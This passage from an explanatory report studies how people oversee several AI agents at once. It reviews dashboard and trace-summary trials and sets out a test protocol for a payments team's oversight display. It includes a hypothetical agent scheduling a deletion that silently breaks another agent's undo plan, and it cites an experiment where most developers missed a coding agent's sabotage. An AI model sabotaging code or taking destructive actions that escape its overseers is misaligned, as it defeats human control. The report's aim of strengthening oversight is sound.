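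Neither participants' feeling of control nor their success in redirecting agents improved reliably. With 16 people, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The published figures are consistent with a gain of up to about 1.3 points in feeling of control, but not with one as large as the 2.6-point gain in sense of progress.

Some participants thought the tool had removed chores that kept them familiar with the work. With ordinary tools, they had to work out what an agent was doing each time they returned to it, which refreshed their memory. One spoke of "giving up my internal representation". Another, who preferred the ordinary tools, reported "not thinking as hard". A third felt less inclined to ask an agent follow-up questions or inspect its work closely.

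These remarks come from a few people, and nobody tested whether they understood the code less well. The flight-strip experiments also give some reason for doubt, since controllers coped well without writing on the strips. But the controllers were still directing traffic, whereas a developer whose agents write the code may have little left to do except keep track of the agents.

### Why the trial does not isolate permanence

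The dashboard's cards blink, so it is partly an alert display, and the 63% should not be credited only to its staying in view. It was built to flag when agents finished or needed input, and a plain alert queue might have raised the rating for noticing those events just as much. The better sense of overall progress more likely came from the board itself, because no single alert would show how much work was finished and how much was left.

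The planning view may account for much of the extra speed. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the links between tickets rose from 3.44 to 5.50. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most tended to have the largest increases in tickets finished. Improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they switched to ordinary tools, for example by asking which tickets changed the same file.

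Developers in the comparison setup could also keep every session permanently visible, because everyone had a laptop and two large monitors and could arrange windows as they liked. The trial therefore compared an organised overview, with planning and alerts added, against whatever people improvised with ordinary tools in 20 minutes.

Participants also rated their own awareness. They knew which tool was new and worked for the company that had built it, so some may have rated it generously. Controllers in the air traffic experiments misjudged their own awareness and even how long they had watched the radar. Long and colleagues did not stop the work to ask what an agent would do next, so they did not measure how well developers could predict it. Each developer also worked alone, so the study did not test shared use.

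For the payments team, ParallelPilot's planning view may be more useful than its dashboard. On the dashboard, agent 7's card would be blue, indicating no problem, while it scheduled the deletion, because the agent had not stalled, failed or asked anything. About four hours earlier, an analysis of the twelve morning plans could match agent 7's clean-up with agent 3's undo plan, provided both plans named the old tables.

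### Three ways to summarise a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work once they notice it has finished. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, steps and screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and checked them with the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

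The second study tried three shorter summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text with citations explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family wanted no guest passes.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
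|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design was tested with different questions, so the flowchart may have done poorly partly because its questions were harder. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

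The payments overseers could easily make the same mistake. Agent 7 might list the old tables, confirm that every row exists in the new database, and schedule the deletion for a quiet moment. Each step is sensible, and a flowchart would make the sequence look tidy. A specification could include the line "assumes that no other plan needs these tables", which is the one point an overseer has to doubt. Diagrams may still help show how plans depend on each other, as the payments rows do. Given the flowchart's result, though, people may not spot what is missing from a diagram of an agent's own steps.

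### Faster and more confident, with as many misses

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption brought up the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the usual spread between individual results:

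g ≈ (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation

A small correction then adjusts for the low number of participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
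| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first row means that people who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. That saving is roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation of their times, which was about 62 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, someone of average speed with the new interface would be faster than about 74% of people with the ordinary trace. However, the interval includes zero, so the new interface may not save any time.

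In accuracy, 0.18 amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48 (37 against 35). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages for each kind of answer imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where people who missed an error were 1.2 points more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. Again assuming a bell curve, the average person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the ordinary trace. The difference is based on 11 misses with each interface, and its interval only just excludes zero. The study did not test whether confident people act differently, but an overseer who feels sure about a deletion is probably less likely to ask a colleague than one who is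 unsure.

The summaries' design may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met. Any ticks on the payments screen should come from the same system records as its other marks.

Participants in the second and third studies judged work that the agent had already finished, so nobody had to notice a problem during a run or stop it in time. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly set artificial checking tasks like these. In the third study, participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep a summary of requirements always visible and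 update it as it works, but they did not test this.

Even if the 41-second saving is real, it would make little difference in the case of agent 7's deletion, because it would raise the time available for noticing the mark only from 10 minutes to just under 11.

### Looking up facts in a recorded run

The trial of *AgentGUI* had a more encouraging result. The program shows several agents as workers in a cartoon office, each at a desk with its own activity feed, files and timeline. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two recorded runs, viewing one run in *AgentGUI* and the other in the dashboard supplied with the agent. With *AgentGUI*, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. Without one very low score, the supplied dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

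So a better view can make people more accurate as well as faster. But participants were looking for facts, such as how the agent had divided its time or which files it had produced, and they knew from the quiz where to look. An overseer could answer all these questions about agent 7, including when its job would run and which tables it would delete, without realising that the job endangered agent 3's plan. Participants also viewed one run at a time, and the researchers leave live steering of several agents to future work.

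In a second experiment with the program, an automated manager checked small AI models' work and sent them back to finish it. This raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The rate measured only whether the 15 required files existed, though it could easily be mistaken for a measure of their content.

Drone research has come closer to measuring foresight. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising a drone fleet, paused a simulation to question people on each level of situation awareness, including projection (predicting what will happen next). It scored each prediction on whether it fitted the reason given, so a well-argued prediction could earn a point even if it turned out wrong.

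### What current products show

The makers of coding agents now offer overviews of several agents, which by default list sessions sorted by status. Claude Code's is called agent view. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, and says in *Agent view in Claude Code* that users can "jump in only when Claude needs" them.

Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that groups sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", with those that need the user near the top. Each row has a coloured icon and a one-line summary, which a small AI model writes at the end of each turn. Between summaries, the row shows text from the session's recent output. One key opens a panel with the latest output or question, and another opens the full conversation. The program also sends a notification when a session finishes,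 fails or needs input. It therefore combines an overview, alerts and a lookup tool, but the overview stays in view only if the user leaves it open.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, takes a similar approach. In *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025), it promises that users can see task status at a glance and step in when the agent needs input. Two months later, GitHub put all the sessions for one code repository in a single list and grouped similar steps in their logs (*Introducing the Agents tab in your repository*, 2026). The list is partly shared, since it can include sessions that a colleague started, according to *Managing agent sessions*. Users can click to see the agent's reasoning and the tools it used.

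These lists suit independent tasks that don't need someone watching every step, which is the work Anthropic recommends agent view for. A developer with three unrelated bug fixes mainly needs to know which one is waiting for her. The payments agents, however, are not independent. Agent view can group sessions by folder, but it has no closer way to show what they share, and all twelve payments agents might work in the same folder.

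Suppose the payments team relied on such a list. Once agent 7 had scheduled the deletion, its task would be done, so its row would turn green and move to the "Completed" group at the bottom, where the list can hide rows behind a count such as "6 more". The deletion would not run for another 20 minutes, but an overseer who checked the list every minute would see that the agent had succeeded.

### Awareness of progress and judgment of content

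Across these trials, people seem to become better informed about how the work is going but no better at judging whether it is right. No trial measured both in the same people. Long and colleagues measured awareness and speed. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of their participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose ordinary tools. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well people judged work, but only finished work by one agent at a time.

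Other experiments support this pattern. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily spotted faulty code when a failed check drew attention to it, but left most silent defects unfixed. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Judging the content of an agent's work seems to depend on knowing the work itself, which people don't learn from practice at following agents.

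A plain warning may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for missing the sabotage was that people had barely reviewed the code.

Some results suggest that displays can improve judgment. The consequence view for approval prompts probably reduced unsafe approvals a little, and *AgentGUI* improved the accuracy of lookups. Both displays prominently showed evidence about the question people had to answer, whereas a status list shows which agent needs attention next.

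People may contribute most when they can inspect what the agents have produced. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of AI agents on three laboratory experiments. Of the agents' errors that were caught, the person caught 12% in the first two experiments and 26% in the third, often by looking at plots of the results. The study had no comparison without plots. The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical or scientific sense. This suggests that a person adds something different from another automatic check.

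The payments team can apply this by showing results beside the statuses. The backups row could show the date and outcome of the last restore test instead of "backup complete". The row for the old tables could show whether agent 3's undo plan worked when tested on a copy of the database. If the plan fails on a copy without those tables, the overseer has direct evidence that agent 7's deletion would break the plan.

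The team should also distinguish between an agent's report that it has finished and a person's acceptance of the work. ParallelPilot prompts the developer to check a result before its card moves to the finished column. In the payments move, agent 7's task should stay open until its scheduled job runs or someone cancels the job. The entry could read "deletion pending, 20 minutes left, effect on undo plan not checked" and link to the row for the old tables.

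## Testing whether a display improves foresight

Before the payments team relies on its wall screen, it should check that overseers stop more conflicts in time with the screen than with their existing alert queue and log search. It can test this on recordings of earlier agent runs, with conflicts planted among the ordinary deletions. The team should write down its pass marks first, let the overseers practise, run the sessions, and only then look at the results.

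The main measure should be how many conflicts the overseers stop in time, because the display is meant to help them do that. Asking them what they know and expect can help explain a poor result.

### Asking overseers what they know

Mantua's *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that operational testers have no single standard way to measure situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools and found limited evidence for most of them. The best-supported tool was Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation, hides the screens and asks the participant questions such as "Which plans still need the old tables?" The score is the share of correct answers.

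SAGAT requires freezing the task, which limits its use in real work, as Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. Freezing a recording is easy, but SAGAT also tests memory, so an overseer who knows where to find a fact on the wall gets no credit if she can't recall it.

In the situation-present assessment method (SPAM), the tester asks a question while the task keeps running and the screens stay visible, then times the answer. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), researchers telephoned air traffic controllers, who took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 to answer the question. Timing the two separately helps distinguish a busy controller from one who can't find the answer. But the calls interrupt the work, and student controllers in a later simulation performed worse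 just after a question.

The choice of method can therefore favour one display over another. SAGAT may underestimate the benefit of a permanent view, because people who can always look at the information have less reason to memorise it. SPAM may overestimate that benefit, because its questions prompt the overseer to check things she would have to think of herself in real work, such as whether agent 7's deletion affects agent 3's plan.

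Durso and colleagues compared both methods with self-ratings and planted errors, using 12 instructors who controlled simulated traffic. Instructors who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer control actions left to perform at the end, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. The four who did well only on the present had an average of 24 actions left, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. The groups are tiny and the statistical threshold was lenient, but the result is a good reason to score the two kinds of question separately.

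Good answers also don't guarantee good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, answers to neither kind of question predicted how many planted errors a controller working alone would catch.

### Scoring predictions against the recording

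A tester can also stop the recording, ask the overseer what will happen in the next half hour, and compare her answer with what happened. Vortac and colleagues did this when they asked controllers to draw future flight paths. They kept only aircraft whose heading the controller had drawn to within 30 degrees, which left 71 of 100. Such exclusions can change the result, so the payments team should set its exclusion rules before the test.

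Those controllers were also predicting turns they would order themselves, so the score partly measured whether they stuck to their plans. A recording avoids this problem because the overseer can't change what the agents do next.

Each overseer needs two scores, the share of irreversible actions she predicted and the share of her predictions that came true. With only the first score, an overseer could do well by listing every possible action. Suppose a recording contains ten irreversible actions. One overseer makes eight predictions and six come true, so she scores 60% and 75%. Another makes 30 predictions and eight come true, so she scores 80% and 27%.

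The wall already shows scheduled jobs, so viewers can predict that a job will run just by reading the display. The tester should instead ask about consequences, such as which plan will stop working if the job runs.

### Planting faults that no alarm covers

The controllers in the 1999 experiment caught about half of the planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly. Durso and colleagues suspected that catching these errors depended mainly on awareness of the present, since each one could be noticed as it happened. A test of foresight needs faults that look harmless at first and cause damage later, as agent 7's deletion does.

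In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a useful method, though they designed it to test AI monitors rather than people. They made five small changes to a program's behaviour, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with an approximate one. The program's existing tests had to pass before and after each change. A new test for that behaviour had to pass before the change and fail after it, whether or not the other four were present. After two rounds of review, people agreed on the explanations for 468 of the 500 changes.

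For each planted conflict, the payments team can make similar checks:

- No existing alarm rule fires when the conflict is in the recording.
- Agent 3's undo plan works on a copy of the database without the deletion, and fails on a copy with it.
- Adding the other planted conflicts does not change either result.

Sun and colleagues also took records of real coding sessions and cut them just before a user objected to something. The team can do the same with its own near misses. These cases will be more realistic than invented conflicts, but they include only problems that somebody noticed.

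The overseers may know that the recordings contain faults, but not which kind or when.

### Equal hits, different overseers

A hit is a conflict that the overseer pauses in time, and a false alarm is a harmless deletion that she pauses. Here are two invented overseers who each judged 20 conflicts and 100 harmless deletions:

| | Conflicts paused | Harmless deletions paused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
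| First overseer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2.49 |
| Second overseer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.09 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone tells the two kinds of deletion apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Using unrounded z values, d′ is about 2.49 for the first overseer (0.84 − (−1.64)) and about 1.09 for the second (0.84 − (−0.25)). Someone who guessed at random would score about zero.

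The second overseer catches conflicts partly because she pauses deletions so readily. If she paused only 5% of harmless deletions, with the same ability to tell them from conflicts, she would catch about 29% of conflicts. At her actual rate, she would pause about 12 of the 29 harmless deletions in the payments move, while the first overseer would pause one or two. A display could raise the hit rate in the same way just by making people nervous.

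The formula assumes that the evidence for both kinds of deletion follows bell curves of equal width. It also gives an infinite score when someone catches everything or never raises a false alarm. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of pauses for each kind of deletion and 1 to the total number of deletions of that kind. The team should also report the raw counts.

### Time left when the overseer acts

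If an overseer pauses agent 7's deletion 12 minutes after the agent schedules it, 8 of the 20 minutes remain. The remaining time is the margin for a slower colleague or a failed first attempt.

Averaging the time left before a conflict only over the conflicts that people caught can make the worse display score higher. Suppose overseers catch 5 of 10 conflicts with one display, with 12 minutes left on average, and 9 of 10 with another, with 8 minutes left on average. The first display scores higher if the misses are left out. If each miss counts as zero minutes, the first display averages 6 minutes and the second averages 7.2.

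### Results that can mislead

Preference is easy to measure but doesn't establish that a display improves foresight. In the trial by Long and colleagues, 14 of 16 developers preferred the new dashboard, although they felt no more in control of the agents. Preferences also vary between people. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to rank four ways of presenting an agent's work, every design was one person's favorite and another's least favorite. Confidence is no better as a measure of foresight, since a later interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made people more confident in their mistakes.

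Throughput can rise because people check less. The payments team, for example, could finish sooner by never pausing a deletion. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic says business customers who let a classifier replace most approval prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That is a benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions anyone foresaw.

Time spent looking is ambiguous too. An overseer may look longer at the row in the old tables because she is reasoning about it, because she can't understand it or because her mind has wandered.

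### Comparing the three displays directly

The payments team's test can show whether its screen works better than its existing tools, but not whether this is because the screen is permanent. To test that, researchers would need to use the same recordings and present the same facts as a permanent shared view, as alerts or through a lookup tool. Each person would use only one display, because people in Long and colleagues' trial carried habits from the new tool back to the old ones.

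| Group | What is visible without asking | How to see the rows of tables |
|---|---|---|
| Alert queue | Items raised by fixed rules | Select an item, which opens the rows for one minute |
| Lookup tool | A blank screen with a search box | Search for a table or an agent, which opens the rows for one minute |
| Permanent view | The rows | They are always open |

All three groups see the same drawing once it is open, so a better layout can't explain any difference between them. The trial of *AgentGUI* is a partial model for this design. Both of its interfaces offered the same categories of information, and each recording was shown equally often in both. The trial also used more than one recording of each task so that the result wouldn't depend on a single unusual run.

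In the experiment, the permanent view must not contain hidden alerts, so new marks should appear without colour, movement or sound. On the payments screen, a bar turns red when a deletion threatens it, which is effectively an alarm. A fourth group could use the full payments screen together with the queue, since a real team would want both.

The planted faults should include some that trigger an alarm rule and some that don't. The queue ought to do best on faults that trigger a rule, and the permanent view on the rest. If the permanent view wins by the same margin on both kinds, the researchers should suspect that its users had better training or more enthusiasm.

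People may do better with a new display because they try harder, or worse because they struggle to read it. Everyone should practise until they can answer simple questions about a recording quickly and correctly, and all groups should spend the same time practising.

Sessions should last about three hours, with the main conflict in the last hour. A 20-minute trial could end before attention fades as much as it did in the vigilance experiments.

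A separate experiment is needed to test the effect of sharing the permanent view. Teams of three would see the view either on one wall display, with each person's selections visible, or on three private monitors. Both kinds of team could talk freely and would divide responsibility in the same way. All teams would have three people because comparing a team at a wall with one person at a desk would mix the effect of sharing with the effect of having more people.

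### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose each person meets one conflict that no alarm covers and either stops it in time or does not. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who catch the conflict with each display, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With the earlier estimates of 50% for trace reading and 84% for an overview, n is 7.84 × 0.3844 ÷ 0.1156, which rounds up to 27. With shares of 50% and 65%, n is 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, which rounds up to 167.

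The 84% is based on invented probabilities, so planning for such a large gain would be unwise. Three groups of 167 would require 501 people and about 1,500 hours of watching. The 2026 dashboard trials had 8 to 16 people in each comparison.

Giving each person several conflicts reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. If each person is given m conflicts and r is the correlation between one person's results, the number needed becomes n × [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ m. The table assumes r is 0.3.

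| Shares caught | One conflict each | One conflict each, stricter level for three comparisons | Six conflicts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 84% | 27 per group | 35 per group | 12 per group |
| 50% and 65% | 167 per group | 223 per group | 70 per group |

The stricter level divides the 5% risk among the three possible pairs of displays. If r were 1, extra conflicts would add nothing. Extra conflicts also make danger more common, which keeps people more alert than they would be on a real shift.

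In the comparison of shared and private views, each team counts as one data point because its members influence each other. With three people per team, two groups of 27 teams would need 162 people, and two groups of 167 would need 1,002.

### Acceptance rules for the payments screen

The payments team has three overseers, not 501, but it only needs to know how those three perform, so it can count conflicts instead of people. It needs about 27 conflicts with each display, or nine per overseer.

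Each overseer watches six different three-hour recordings alone, three with the existing tools and three with the wall. Every recording contains 3 conflicts and 12 harmless deletions. The overseers use the displays in different orders, and the team assigns the recordings so that some overseers watch each one with the existing tools and others watch it with the wall. The recording continues after a pause, so an early success doesn't end the session. This takes 18 hours per overseer, plus practice.

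| What the team measures | Rule for accepting the wall |
|---|---|
| Conflicts paused before the job runs | At least 7 more out of 27 than with the existing tools |
| Harmless deletions paused | No more than 11 out of 108, and a higher d′ than with the existing tools |
| Conflicts in the last hour of each session | More caught than with the existing tools |
| Each overseer's own results | Nobody catches fewer conflicts with the wall |
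| Faults that already raise an alarm | Nobody misses one because she was watching the wall |

If the true rates are 50% and 84%, the wall has about an 80% chance of passing the first rule. If the displays are equally good, it has at most about a 4% chance of passing. The other rules lower both chances, so the team shouldn't keep adding rules. If about 10% of harmless deletions are paused, the real move would have around three needless pauses.

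The wall display must pass every rule, because an excellent total score could hide the fact that one overseer can't read the screen. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes the same principle for judging AI agents in banks, where a failed safety requirement would block approval however good the average is.

If the wall display fails the test, the team can use the questions to find out whether overseers missed the marks or misunderstood them. The team then needs new conflicts for the next test, because the overseers will remember the old ones.

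A passing result applies only to these three people and this kind of conflict. A new overseer should watch a few recordings before taking over any rows.

### Introducing the wall beside the queue

Suppose the company has two smaller databases to move before the payments database. During the first move, the team uses the wall display alongside the queue and keeps every existing prompt and alarm. Anyone who stops a job records whether they first noticed the problem on the wall, in the queue or in a log, so the team can tell which display helped.

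On the second move, the team adds planted conflicts that cannot run and assigns the rows to named overseers. If the wall display goes blank or shows old data, they return to the queue and hold all deletions of shared tables. They should practise this once, because people used to the wall display may have stopped searching the logs.

The payments move is the third step, and the queue stays in place for it. The team should consider removing prompts only after that, starting with actions it can easily reverse. It should keep human approval for irreversible changes to shared tables, because a good result with recordings is weak evidence about rare disasters.

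### Signs that nobody uses the wall any more

Overseers may stop using the wall without telling anyone, or even noticing. One sign is that they learn of a conflict from a log or a colleague even though it had been marked on the wall for ten minutes. Other signs are longer gaps between row checks, expired notes that nobody removes, and private lists of which agent is using which tables.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on a review when the agents' work becomes more complex. On the payments screen, a deletion that affects four plans should usually take longer to judge than one that affects none. If both take five seconds, overseers are probably clearing marks without reading them.

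The team can also freeze the wall display for ten minutes during a quiet period while a colleague watches the live data elsewhere. An overseer who scans the display every five minutes should notice that the line marking the present has stopped moving. If nobody reports the freeze, the overseers were not relying on the display.

Hsu and colleagues argue that if approval logs show that people approve an agent's steps reflexively, a bank should classify the agent as acting without step-by-step approval, whatever its settings require. By the same reasoning, a payments team whose overseers ignore the wall display should plan as if it had no display, for example by delaying every deletion of a shared table by an hour.

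Even a wall display that people use can become unreliable when the agents change. The team should repeat part of the test after the agents get a new AI model, a new tool or wider permissions, using test conflicts that the changed agents could plausibly cause.
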